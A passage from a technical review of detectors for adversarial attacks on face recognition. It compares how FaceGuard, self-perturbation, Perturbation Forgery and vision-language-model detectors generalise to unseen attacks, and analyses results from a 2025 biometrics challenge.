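| 15 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.2 | 100 |

Among detectors trained at a noise strength of 3 or more, those trained on weak noise also caught strong noise, but those trained on strong noise missed weak noise. Training failed below 3. The detector trained at 2 caught none of the images altered at that strength, and the one trained at 1 flagged about half of the weakly altered faces but almost none of the strongly altered ones. Images altered at 2 still contained enough evidence to detect the attack, since the detector trained at 3 caught 87% of them, but the network failed to learn from such small changes.

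This suggests training at the lowest strength that still works, but the table exaggerates the danger of training at the wrong strength. In a separate test on LFW, FGSM fooled ArcFace less than 1% of the time even at a strength of 15, so most of the images the detector missed would probably have failed as attacks. An operator could judge the risk better from a similar table for DIM, the most successful attack in that test.

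### Changing the photographs or the attacker's aim

Wang and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that a detector trained on LFW fails on attacked faces from CelebA-HQ. They suspect that high resolution and varied backgrounds make detection harder. Image size could contribute, because faint noise is easier to miss among sharp detail than on a soft image. The researchers shrank the CelebA-HQ portraits from 1,024 pixels across to 256, which keeps hair and skin sharp. LFW photographs are only 250 pixels across, so a face cropped from one has to be enlarged, which softens it.

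Detection doesn't always fall sharply on new photographs. The plain image-based network in the FaceGuard comparison did well on three datasets it hadn't trained on, although it had trained on the attacks. Its training set had about 494,000 photographs, and their variety may have helped.

Researchers have largely not measured how far detection falls when the attacker's aim changes from evasion to impersonation, or the reverse. Deb and colleagues tested only evasion, and the cross-attack table from Wang and colleagues doesn't separate the two aims. The fall might be small for gradient attacks, because the attacker changes the goal but keeps the same rule for turning gradients into pixel changes. It is harder to predict for generative attacks, because hiding one's own features and imitating another person's may require changes to different parts of the face. Researchers could measure the fall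 by running one attack at the same strength with each aim, training a detector on each set of images, and testing both detectors on both sets.

### From gradient attacks to learned ones

Deb and colleagues used larger groups of attacks, training each detector on either three gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool) or three others (AdvFaces, GFLM and SemanticAdv) and testing it on all six. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, as in their main comparison. Bold figures mark attacks the detector had not seen in training.

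| Detector | Training attacks | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | AdvFaces | GFLM | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image-based network | Gradient | 94.5% | 92.2% | 94.1% | **68.6%** | **50.0%** | **50.2%** |
| Plain image-based network | Other three | **84.5%** | **57.0%** | **72.3%** | 81.4% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| Massoli's LSTM | Gradient | 74.6% | 86.4% | 94.7% | **62.4%** | **50.0%** | **50.0%** |
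| Massoli's LSTM | Other three | **52.7%** | **65.4%** | **54.8%** | 81.4% | 92.6% | 96.8% |

An accuracy of 50% here means the detector flagged attacked faces as often as clean ones. After training on gradient attacks, the plain network reached 94.5% on FGSM, so it must have passed at least 89% of the clean photographs and flagged at most 11%. Its 50% accuracy on GFLM therefore means it caught at most 11% of the warped faces.

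The gap was smaller in the other direction, but it varied a lot between attacks. By the same calculation, the plain network trained on the other three attacks caught about 70% of FGSM images, 46% of DeepFool images and only 15% of PGD images. FGSM altered the images more visibly than PGD did, which may explain part of the difference. But DeepFool altered them least, so visibility can't explain all of it.

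In a separate test, Deb and colleagues trained a detector on FGSM alone and found that it failed to detect PGD. This seems to contradict the 99.9% that Wang and colleagues report for the same pair of attacks, but Deb and colleagues also changed the photographs, training on CASIA-WebFace and testing on LFW, while Wang and colleagues used CelebA-HQ for both. Differences between the networks probably affected the results too. A drop in detection measured with one detector and one set of photographs may not hold for others.

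### Whether object classifiers have the same gap

Detectors for object images also fail on new attacks, as the uncertainty-based detector did in the CIFAR-10 test by Ma and colleagues. Wang and colleagues provide a closer comparison with faces. They trained detectors on artificial noise, without any real attacks, and tested this approach on faces and objects with the same seven gradient attacks and the same pixel limit. On faces, the AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 on CelebA-HQ and were at least 0.997 on LFW. On objects, they ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.98 to 0.99 on ImageNet. TIM, which smooths its noise, was the hardest of the seven to detect on both CelebA-HQ and CIFAR-10.

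The gap doesn't appear to be specific to faces for gradient attacks, but the evidence is thinner for generative attacks. Wang and colleagues' later paper on perturbation forgery, which covers both objects and faces, describes generative attacks as a general problem for earlier detectors because the noise is unevenly spread over the image. But the 2023 cross-attack table has no counterpart for objects, so we can't tell whether detection would fall as steeply for a generative attack on, say, pictures of cars as it did for makeup, where it dropped to zero.

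### Holding out a whole family of attacks

Recent benchmarks combine adversarial faces with deepfakes and physical attacks, such as printed photographs and screen replays. *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UniAttackData, which has videos of 1,800 people. Each person appears in genuine footage, physical attacks and 12 digital attacks (six deepfake and six adversarial), so a detector can't succeed simply by learning which people appear in attacks.

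The benchmark has one test in which the training data includes every attack family, and two harder tests. In the first harder test, the detector trains on digital attacks and is tested only on physical ones. The second swaps the two families. The main score is the average of the missed-attack rate and the false-alarm rate, so random guessing scores 50%.

ResNet50, a standard image network, had an average error of 1.4% with all attack families in training and 34.6% when one was missing. The error of the detector that Fang and colleagues designed rose from 0.5% to 22.4%. Part of the increase came from the threshold, which they set on known attacks. ResNet50's error was 19.5% at the threshold that makes the two error rates equal on the test images, but an operator couldn't have chosen that threshold in advance.

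*FA³-CLIP* (2025) faults the easier test for using digital attacks involving the same people in training and testing. It introduces stricter tests that use different people for each and leave either the deepfakes or the adversarial faces out of training. ResNet50's average error was 25.9% when the adversarial faces were left out, compared with 4.9% when nothing was left out.

ResNet50's average error of 25.9% understates how badly it detected the new attacks, because the score also counts familiar ones. The test set had 4,500 clean faces and 10,731 attacked ones, of which 5,306 were adversarial. The average error and the overall accuracy of 64.35% together imply that ResNet50 missed about 5,340 attacks and wrongly flagged about 90 clean faces. If it missed familiar attacks about as rarely as it did when nothing was held out, it missed more than 90% of the adversarial faces.

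The detector proposed in *FA³-CLIP* had the opposite weakness. By the same calculation, it missed fewer than 5% of adversarial faces when they were new to it, but about a third of deepfakes when those were new. Its success with adversarial faces could come from its analysis of high-frequency detail, where faint noise tends to show up, or from the network it builds on, which had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images.

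Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) collected a larger dataset, UniAttackData+, for *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*. It has nearly 700,000 videos of 2,875 people, with 54 kinds of attack. Its three tests differ in what is new to the detector. The first uses new people but known attacks. The second uses new methods from known families, such as a face-swapping program that the detector hasn't seen. In the third, the detector is trained on flat physical attacks, digital editing and adversarial faces, then tested on three-dimensional masks and images from modern generative models. The table gives average errors for four of the nine detectors.

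| Detector | New people | New methods | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPTune, proposed by Liu and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| *FA³-CLIP* | 8.3% | 35.8% | 44.4% |
| CLIP, image part only | 9.4% | 28.8% | 49.9% |
| CDCN++, designed for physical attacks | 12.8% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

All nine detectors got worse from each test to the next. Good results on known attacks did not predict good results on new ones. For example, FA³-CLIP ranked second on known attacks but second to last on new methods, while CDCN++ rose from sixth to second.

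The new-methods test is the relevant one for adversarial faces, because the new-types test includes adversarial attacks in training. But the new-methods test draws its training videos from all 2,875 people, so everyone in the test also appears in the training data. The detector might make more errors on people it wasn't trained on.

Later work still finds sizeable errors on new methods. *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance* (2026) uses the MS-UFAD dataset to train on attacks from ten generation methods and test on attacks from 30 methods, with different people in the test set. Average errors ranged from 12.3% to 19.3%. There is no matching test on known methods, so these figures don't show how much of the error comes from the change of attack.

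Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues (2026) achieved the lowest error on UniAttackData in *DINO-VPT*, an average of 0.63% with either physical or digital attacks held out of training. During training, they altered some genuine faces to imitate the missing family of attacks, using colour distortion and screen-like patterns for physical attacks and distorted geometry for digital ones. Without these imitations, the error was 16.6%. They chose the imitations for each test knowing which family would be missing, which an operator preparing for an unknown attack wouldn't know.

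Gallin-Martel and colleagues did not imitate adversarial attacks because they had no reliable way to do it. In the test where all the digital attacks were new, about half of those attacks were adversarial, yet the average error was only 0.81%. The detector therefore missed at most about 3% of the adversarial examples, although it had never trained on one.

The way the dataset was made may have helped the detector. Fang and colleagues produced every digital attack by finding the face in each frame, altering it and blending it back into the background. If this procedure leaves its own traces, a detector could use them to flag all 12 digital attacks without learning anything about adversarial noise. Researchers could check this by putting genuine faces through the same procedure, without an attack, and counting how many the detector flags.

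## Training a detector for attacks it has not seen

A detector trained on saved examples of one attack tends to learn that attack's texture. Training on artificial examples that vary more than any single attack might make it somewhat better at detecting attacks it has not seen. FaceGuard (2020) trains a network to generate such examples. Self-perturbation (2023) makes them by applying hand-written rules to real faces, and Perturbation Forgery (2025) makes them by continually changing the statistics of one real attack's noise.

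### FaceGuard: inventing attacks during training

Deb and colleagues train a generator, a detector and a cleaner at the same time. The generator G takes a clean face x and a list z of 128 random numbers, and outputs a change to add to the face:

x′ = x + G(x, z)

Training adjusts the generator to lower a total of four terms:

L_G = 10 × L_match + L_size + L_real − L_div

L_match is the average cosine similarity between the FaceNet embeddings of the original face x and the altered face x′. Lowering it moves the two embeddings apart, so the generator learns to evade recognition.

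L_size keeps the change small:

L_size = average of max(3, |G(x, z)|)

Here |G(x, z)| is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The term has the same value for every change of length 3 or less, so it discourages only longer ones. FaceGuard's images have 160 by 160 pixels, or 76,800 colour values. A length of 3 allows a change of about 3 out of 255 in every value, or about 12 out of 255 if the change covers only a twentieth of the picture.

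L_real comes from a discriminator, the fake-detecting network in any GAN, and falls when the discriminator mistakes an altered face for a real one.

L_div measures how much the generator varies its changes to the same face when the random numbers differ:

L_div = average of |G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)|₁ / |z₁ − z₂|₁

The bars with a small 1 mean the sum of all absolute differences. If the random numbers had no effect on the generator's output, both changes would be identical and the ratio would be 0. Two random lists differ by about 144 in total. If the two changes differed by 0.01 in each colour value, they would differ by 768 in total, and the ratio would be 768/144, or about 5.3. L_G has a minus sign before the ratio, so training favours a high ratio. Without this term, the generator would produce only one altered version of each face at any point in training, and the detector could overfit to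 those few patterns.

The detector D is a small network with four convolutional layers. It sees clean faces and the generator's current output, and training lowers

L_D = −average of [log(1 − D(x)) + log D(x′)]

where D's score runs from 0 for clean to 1 for adversarial. Training pushes the generator to fool the discriminator and FaceNet, but never the detector. If it had to fool the detector too, its changes would become ever harder to find, until the detector gave every image a score near 0.5.

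Deb and colleagues tested this reasoning by removing one part of the design at a time. The table gives the accuracy on LFW, where guessing would score 50%.

| How the detector trained | AdvFaces | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| On the six test attacks, without a generator | 91.7% | 97.1% |
| On images saved from a finished generator | 52.0% | 69.4% |
| As the discriminator, which the generator must fool | 50.0% | 75.3% |
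| Alongside the generator, without the diversity term | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| Alongside the generator, with the diversity term | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from training the two networks together. The generator's changes look different after 5,000 training steps than after 100,000, so a detector trained alongside it learns from a long series of attacks, while one trained on saved images learns only from the last of them. The diversity term further cuts the error rate from 1.8% to 0.2%.

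The full detector wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 clean photographs and missed 46 of 54,984 attacked ones. Of the missed images, 44 were warped faces. It tended to flag clean photographs of people at extreme angles and to miss attacked faces with hats or other coverings. Its average accuracy was 98.7% on CelebA and 99.4% on FFHQ.

FaceGuard's detector caught 99.5% of warped images, even though its generator only adds pixel changes. A plain network trained on gradient attacks had caught at most 11%. Deb and colleagues think the varied training images force the detector to draw a tight boundary around real faces. As with UniAttackData, the detector may also be picking up a trace that the attack programs share, for example from resampling the picture. The later studies of self-perturbation and Perturbation Forgery left FaceGuard out of their comparisons, so the evidence for it comes from the team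 that built it.

All six test attacks were evasions. Training for impersonation would require L_match to reward similarity to another person. The detector's only input is pixels, so its ability to detect evasion may partly carry over to impersonation, but the experiments do not show how much.

FaceGuard also needs a face matcher whose gradients are available during training. That matcher can differ from the one FaceGuard protects, as when Deb and colleagues trained with FaceNet and tested on attacks against ArcFace.

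### FaceGuard's cleaner

The cleaner P estimates the attacker's change and subtracts it from the image:

x_clean = x′ − P(x′)

Its training rewards high similarity between the embeddings of x_clean and the original face. It penalises differences from the original pixels, large corrections, and cleaned images that the detector still scores as adversarial.

The cosine similarity between the generator's change and the cleaner's correction averaged 0.52. The cleaner did better when the change covered a small area and did poorly on faint changes across the whole face. Larger changes were easier to detect but harder to undo. With FaceGuard, ArcFace accepted 77% of attacked genuine pairs, compared with 61% for the best earlier cleaner.

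### Self-perturbation: imitating attacks by rule

Wang and colleagues leave half of the real training faces unchanged, alter the other half with simple artificial patterns instead of a generator, and train a detector to separate the two groups. This requires neither attack images nor access to a face matcher.

The first two patterns imitate gradient attacks. Point noise changes each pixel by a random amount in a random direction. It resembles the noise from attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which can change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways. Block noise gives all the pixels in a small random neighbourhood the same change, and resembles the smoothed noise of TIM. In both cases, the software limits every change to 5 out of 255 and adds the result to the face.

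The third pattern imitates generative attacks. Face recognition networks rely heavily on detailed areas such as the eyes, nose and mouth, so a generative attack is likely to change those areas most. Its changes need soft edges to look natural. The software therefore picks detailed pixels at random inside the outline of the facial features and places small patches of gradually changing colour there. The limit of 5 out of 255 applies to these patches too.

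A patch that covers a small part of the face may have little effect on a score averaged over the whole picture. The detector avoids this by dividing the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, scoring each region, and using the most suspicious score. Scores above 0 count as adversarial. If one region scores 5 and the other 48 score −1, the average is −0.88 and the picture would pass as clean, but the maximum is 5, so the detector flags it.

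However, one odd region is also enough for the detector to flag an unaltered photograph. If each region had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the regions were independent, the whole photograph would have a 4.8% chance. In practice, neighbouring regions overlap, so the real figure would differ.

The last component discourages the detector from classifying unfamiliar faces as clean. It models the features of real faces as a normal distribution, draws artificial points from its sparse outer region, and trains the detector to classify those points as outliers.

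The table shows what each pattern contributes on CelebA-HQ portraits. The first three rows are AUCs for a plain Xception network trained on a single pattern, and the last row is for the complete method.

| Training pattern | FGSM | TIM | TIPIM | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point noise | 0.996 | 0.645 | 0.686 | 0.508 | 0.501 |
| Block noise | 0.814 | 0.989 | 0.817 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
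| Colour patches | 0.655 | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Complete method | 0.997 | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.897 |

Point noise alone is almost perfect on FGSM but no better than guessing on the two makeup attacks. The complete method does better than any single pattern on every attack except TIM, where block noise alone scores slightly higher. Using the maximum over regions raised the AUC from 0.900 to 0.966 on Adv-Makeup and from 0.820 to 0.897 on AMT-GAN. Outlier training added at most 0.015 on any attack in the ablation.

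The detector had not seen these attacks, but Wang and colleagues already knew their general types when designing the patterns. They studied how gradient and generative attacks change a face, then wrote rules to imitate those changes. The results show that the rules cover other attacks of the same types. The results are weaker evidence about attacks that work differently, such as warping, which was not in the test.

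The detector also depends on the photographs, since training on LFW did not carry over to CelebA-HQ.

### Perturbation Forgery: varying the noise of one attack

Wang and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with a method that starts from a real attack, usually FGSM. They run the attack on 1,000 images and subtract each original from its altered version. This leaves 1,000 noise images, which they turn into lists of numbers z₁ to z_N. They then compute the mean and covariance of these lists:

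μ = (1/N) × (z₁ + … + z_N)

Σ = (1/N) × [(z₁ − μ)(z₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (z_N − μ)(z_N − μ)ᵀ]

The mean μ gives the average change at each pixel, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the changes. For each training batch i, the method shifts both at random:

μ_i = μ + α_i × m_i

Σ_i = Σ + β_i × V_i

The entries of m_i and V_i are random numbers from a standard bell curve. The scale α_i is a random number between −3 and 3, and β_i lies between 0 and 0.005. The method then draws new noise from a Gaussian (here, a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i. Since m_i varies independently from pixel to pixel, shifting the mean gives each batch its own pattern of point noise.

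This noise would cover the whole picture, whereas generative attacks tend to concentrate their changes. The method therefore multiplies the noise by a mask that is 1 at some pixels and 0 elsewhere:

x′ = x + noise × mask

One network marks the parts of the picture that stand out, and another marks the parts that matter most for classifying it. The mask keeps a pixel if at least one network marked it and it lies on a sharp edge or in fine detail. In each batch, half of the images get this masked noise and the other half stay clean.

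Removing the restriction to edges lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.52, which is near chance, on object photographs altered by one diffusion-based attack. Removing either of the two networks lowered the AUC by at most 0.02 on any attack. The choice of starting attack mattered little on CIFAR-10, where every choice gave AUCs above 0.99. The number of noise images mattered more, with the AUC on PGD rising from 0.83 with 100 images to 0.99 with 500.

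The table compares Perturbation Forgery with two earlier methods on faces. The diffusion-based detector is EPSAD, from 2023. A diffusion model is a network that makes pictures by removing noise step by step.

| Attack | Perturbation Forgery | Self-perturbation | Diffusion-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPIM (faint noise) | 0.989 | 0.926 | 0.965 |
| Sticker | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.946 |
| Glasses | 0.9999 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
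| Mask | 0.9999 | 0.986 | 0.958 |
| Adv-Makeup | 0.976 | 0.966 | not reported |
| AMT-GAN | 0.922 | 0.897 | not reported |

The near-perfect scores on physical attacks may overstate the detector's ability. The photographs came from LFW, a collection of old news pictures, so software must have pasted the stickers, glasses and masks onto the faces. A detector could succeed by finding the pasted edges, which a real object worn in front of a camera would not have. As in LiBRe's test, there were no clean photographs of people in harmless masks or patterned glasses.

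Despite its AUC of 0.922 on AMT-GAN, the detector may miss most of these attacks when false alarms must be rare. If the scores of clean and attacked faces both followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 37% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Does all attack noise lie near one Gaussian?

Perturbation Forgery assumes that each attack's noise follows a Gaussian, cut off at the pixel limit. It calls two noise distributions "proximal" if the distance between them is below some positive number. Wang and colleagues argue that all attacks with the same pixel limit are proximal, so enough random shifts of one attack's noise will cover the noise of the others.

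FGSM fits the assumption poorly. At a limit of 4 out of 255, it changes nearly every pixel value by exactly +4 or −4. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would put most values between −4 and +4 and about a third outside that range.

The definition of closeness is also too broad. Any two sets of noise within the same pixel limit are a finite distance apart, so there is always a threshold large enough to make them proximal. The same holds for harmless camera noise within that limit and for an untouched photograph, whose noise is zero. Proximity therefore doesn't distinguish attacks from images that haven't been attacked. It also doesn't guarantee that a detector will generalise. In the cross-attack test, a detector trained on PGD caught 6.8% of TIM images, although both attacks had the same pixel limit.

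The covariance step raises practical problems. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so its full covariance matrix has nearly 39 billion entries. A sample of 1,000 noise images can show variation in at most 999 directions. Adding a matrix of random numbers to a covariance matrix doesn't generally produce a valid covariance matrix. An implementation must use some shortcut that isn't in the formulas.

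The theory does not cover stickers and glasses, because they can change pixels by any amount. The detector did best on these attacks, so the masked training images probably explain its success better than the theorem does. The test results are useful evidence, but the theory gives no reason to expect the same results on a new kind of attack.

### Comparing the three methods

| | FaceGuard | Self-perturbation | Perturbation Forgery |
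|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Clean faces and a face matcher with accessible gradients | Clean faces, positions of facial features, and rules based on known attacks | Clean images, at least 500 noise images from one attack, and two networks to build the mask |
| Face attacks tested | Three gradient attacks, AdvFaces, warping and SemanticAdv, all used for evasion | Eight gradient attacks and two makeup attacks | TIPIM, stickers, glasses, masks and two makeup attacks |
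| Result reported by its designers | Average accuracy of 98.7% to 99.8% | AUC of 0.897 to 1.00 | AUC of 0.922 to 0.9999 |
| Left out of the face tests | Impersonation, physical attacks, faces with no original | Warping, physical attacks, faces with no original | Warping, objects worn in front of a camera, faces with no original |

The table can't be used to rank the three methods, because FaceGuard's figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, the others are AUCs, and the attacks and photographs differ. Perturbation Forgery did beat self-perturbation on all six face attacks in the 2025 comparison, but its own designers ran that test. Scores also depend on the set-up. On LFW, self-perturbation's AUC against TIPIM was 1.00 in 2023, when each pixel could change by at most 5 out of 255, and 0.926 in 2025, when the limit was 4. The weaker noise may explain the drop, or the researchers may have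 trained the detector differently.

Speed is unlikely to decide the choice between the two later methods. Self-perturbation took 4.6 seconds per 100 images and Perturbation Forgery 4.9.

Anyone reimplementing these methods should check the signs in the printed formulas. Taken literally, FaceGuard's objective favors identical changes over varied ones, and the self-perturbation algorithm puts its patches on smooth pixels, although the text clearly describes the opposite in both cases. The Perturbation Forgery formula keeps the unlikely noise samples that the text describes as excluded.

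### Faces with no added noise

All three methods train on clean faces with changes added. Kim and colleagues generated faces that pass as a chosen person but have no clean original. These images contain no added change to find, so a detector could only detect that they were generated.

Newer attacks on existing photographs make this distinction less clear. *DiffAttack* (2026) describes several recent methods that alter a diffusion model's latent code, a compressed description of the picture, rather than the pixels directly. A decoder then generates the whole face again from the altered code. The result still has an original, but it may look more like a slightly different photograph than like the original with added noise.

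The most relevant test of Perturbation Forgery used photographs of objects rather than faces. Against two attacks that alter pictures with diffusion models, its AUC was 0.92, and self-perturbation's was 0.89. The older diffusion-based detector scored 0.47 on one attack and 0.15 on the other, so it usually ranked attacked images as cleaner than clean ones. A likely reason is that the attacks used a diffusion model to make their images look natural, and the detector used a similar model to judge whether they did.

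FaceGuard might do better than its design suggests, given its success with warped faces. But none of these experiments included a face generated from scratch, so we don't know whether any of the three methods would detect one.

Existing deepfake detectors may not be a reliable substitute. In 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, two detectors for manipulated faces had AUCs of 0.53 and 0.62 on Adv-Makeup images. On AMT-GAN images, one reached 0.88 and the other 0.65. Wang and colleagues suggest that deepfake generators leave different traces from generators built for adversarial faces.

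Other detectors for generated images rebuild a picture with a diffusion model and measure how much the copy differs from the input. One of these, DIRE, had an AUC of about 0.9 on all five generative attacks in the 2025 tests on objects. But *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that tiny, deliberate changes to an image reduced the accuracy of such detectors to nearly chance. Changes made against one detector also worked on others. The difference between a picture and its copy is so faint that an attacker's noise can easily hide it, and neither adversarial training nor diffusion-based cleaning solved the problem.

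A useful experiment would use one generator to make two sets of faces, one designed to match enrolled people and the other not. A detector that flagged both sets equally would be responding to signs of generation rather than to the attack. That would be enough for a bank that requires a genuine photograph of the customer. It would be less useful for social media pictures, because many people post images they have edited with generative tools for ordinary reasons.

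### Detectors built on vision-language models

Many of the newest detectors use models that process both pictures and text. In *UniShield*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) adapted one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, to detect attacks on faces. They linked each type of attack to its visible signs in a knowledge graph and used the graph to write 52,025 questions and answers for training. In a second stage of training, they rewarded the model for correct answers and for explanations that agreed with the graph.

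The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, correctly labelled 100% of the adversarial faces in its test. But its training data also included adversarial faces, and a version of CLIP, an older network that places pictures close to the captions that describe them, reached 100% after training on the same types of attack. The perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well the larger version would detect new attacks, and Li and colleagues leave unseen types to future work.

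Their comparison with general-purpose models comes closer to testing detection without face-attack training. The models had to choose among six types of attack and a real face, which made the task hard. GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 0.29% of the adversarial faces and Gemini 3 Pro 17.3%. When they only had to tell real faces from attacks of all types, the average of the two error rates was 42% for GPT-5.2 and 37% for Gemini 3 Pro, where guessing would give 50%. Both models date from 2025, so these figures don't describe the best models of late 2026.

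Text descriptions can also help train a detector. For *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance*, researchers at Peking University and Mashang Consumer Finance had a vision-language model describe the flaws in each attacked face, such as a skin tone that differs between face and neck. The detector learned to link parts of the picture with parts of the description. Once trained, it needed only the picture.

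In the study's test on 30 attack methods, detailed descriptions gave an average error of 12.3%, compared with 15.4% for simple labels such as "this is a deepfake face" and 15.9% for training the visual part without text. The study has no separate results for adversarial faces. Descriptions may help less with these than with deepfakes, because faint noise leaves no visible flaw to describe.

Detectors from research on image classifiers rely even less on attack data. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to score how similar each image is to ten captions, including "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". The method finds the combination of scores that varies most across 200 clean images, then uses it to score new images. It needs no attack examples and takes about 0.009 seconds per image.

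This design suits a face matcher in principle, because it requires neither class labels nor access to the recognition network. But Krakover and colleagues tested it on everyday objects and road surfaces, with most attacks limited to pixel changes of 8 out of 255. Weaker noise shifts CLIP's embeddings less, so attacks under the smaller limits common in face tests should be harder to detect. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for small changes, were the hardest attacks to separate from clean images. An operator would also have to take the 200 clean images from its own cameras, or the detector might mistake ordinary sensor noise for an attack.

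*FeatureLens* (2025) uses a simpler method, feeding measurements of the image itself to a small classifier. The paper tests the detector on 16 pairings of training and test attacks and reports large gains over earlier detectors. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, none of which adds makeup or reshapes a face.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with a larger set of general captions. The method measures how the similarity scores spread across seven categories of caption, whether related captions get similar scores, and how much the scores change when the image changes slightly. A small network trained on clean and attacked images then uses these measurements to classify the image as clean or attacked. In tests on three sets of object images, the network kept much of its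 accuracy on attacks it was not trained on.

In those tests, the attacks targeted the same vision-language model that the detector used, so they were bound to disturb its scores. Noise made to fool ArcFace may barely affect how a separate model responds to captions. A test on faces would therefore have to use attacks made against the face matcher.

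## Setting the alarm threshold: lessons of a 2025 blind test

Most published results for detectors come from their designers, who also choose the attacks and photographs. The Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition, part of the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), separated these roles. The Portuguese company Youverse and the University of Coimbra scored every entry on images the entrants had never seen.

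The best entries ranked attacked images above clean ones almost perfectly. Yet one of them flagged 3.5% of clean images and another flagged 17%, largely because their alarm thresholds differed.

### The attacks

Tremoço and colleagues, who organised the challenge, gave the teams clean photographs from CelebA and LFW, altered copies of them, and a software package for making more. The teams could train only on this data. The altered copies came from ten attacks:

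- IFGSM, MIFGSM, DI2FGSM and TI-FGSM repeat small gradient steps, with variations that help the noise transfer to other models.
- PI-FGSM also follows gradients but places its noise in small patches.
- Carlini–Wagner, L-BFGS and DeepFool search for the smallest change that works.
- JSMA changes only the pixels that affect the model's output most.
- An evolutionary attack uses no gradients. It tries many changes and keeps the ones that work best.

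The hidden test used good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. From 11,000 clean pairs and 100,000 pairs of different people, the organisers used four attacks to make 44,000 evasion images and 220,000 impersonation images.

| Test attack | What it does | Aim | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | Places gradient noise in small patches | Both | Yes |
| SI-FGSM | Combines gradients from several scaled copies of the image | Both | No, but similar attacks were |
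| Most significant bit | Changes the leading binary digits of pixel values | Evasion | No |
| Grid occlusion | Draws a grid of black lines over the image | Evasion | No |

### The entries and their results

The winning entry, BioLab-0, came from researchers at two Italian universities. Their PerturbationNet is a small network that detects fine detail. Some of its filters skip pixels, so they cover a wider area without blurring it. The network learns to identify each of the ten training attacks, not just to separate clean images from attacked ones. It adds up the scores of the ten attack classes to decide whether an image has been attacked.

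Suppose an unfamiliar attack looks a little like several known ones. The network might give "clean" a score of 0.40 and each of the ten attacks 0.06. "Clean" has the highest single score, but the attack scores add up to 0.60, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 raises the alarm. Tremoço and colleagues think this design and the team's mild alterations to the training images helped the detector cope with new attacks. They didn't test it with either one removed, so this remains a guess.

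BioLab-1 used the same network with a different amount of training and a different alarm threshold. Team-Roma gave a standard network, ResNet18, several versions of each photograph at once, including a greyscale copy and copies with different levels of JPEG compression. Compression removes some faint noise, so differences between the copies could help reveal an attack.

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged | AUC | F1 score |
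|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 | 0.967 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 | 0.860 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 | 0.950 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 | 0.871 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 | 0 |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. The organisers ranked the entries on each of the four measures and added up the ranks. BioLab-1 tied with Team-Roma, although BioLab-1 flagged 40 times as many clean images. SaeidUCC's detector never raised an alarm, so it ranked first for false alarms and last on the other three measures.

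Grid occlusion was the hardest attack. Team-Roma's AUC on it was only 0.773, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93. This weakness, which Tremoço and colleagues blame for Team-Roma's high missed-attack rate, can explain only part of that rate. An AUC over several attacks is the average of the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of images. Team-Roma's overall AUC was 0.9888, so grids can have made up at most 5% of the attacks. Missing every grid would therefore account for at most 5 percentage points of the 8.73% missed-attack rate. The other misses must have been attacks that the detector mostly ranked well but scored below its threshold.

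The grids were also not difficult for every detector, although the organisers describe the difficulty as universal. If the evasion images were split equally among the four methods, there were 11,000 grids. BioLab-0 missed about 500 attacks in total, so it caught at least 95% of the grids even if every attack it missed was a grid.

### How demanding the test was

PI-FGSM was in the training data, although the organisers describe the test attacks as unseen. SI-FGSM was new, but it belongs to the same family as several training attacks. If the impersonation images were split equally between the two methods, together they produced about 92% of all the attacked images. The missed-attack rates therefore mostly measure detection of one known attack and one closely related to known attacks. The test included no makeup, warped faces or faces generated from scratch.

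The other two methods, flipping bits and adding black grid lines, were new but crude. Flipping the leading binary digit of a pixel value moves it by 128, so a value of 200 becomes 72. The gradient attacks in earlier tests usually moved each value by no more than 5 or 10. Neither new method uses any information about a recognition model, so both are closer to image corruptions than to optimised attacks. A person would notice them at once. They are still a fair test of how a detector handles something unfamiliar, and Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) stressed how little effort they need to defeat recognition systems. Some identity documents have fine lines printed across the photograph, so an operator would need to know whether a detector that catches grids also flags those.

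All the model-based attacks used the same public ArcFace model. A detector could learn traces specific to this model, or to the organisers' software, and then miss the same attack made with another model. Making the test attacks with a second recognition model would have shown how much this affects detection.

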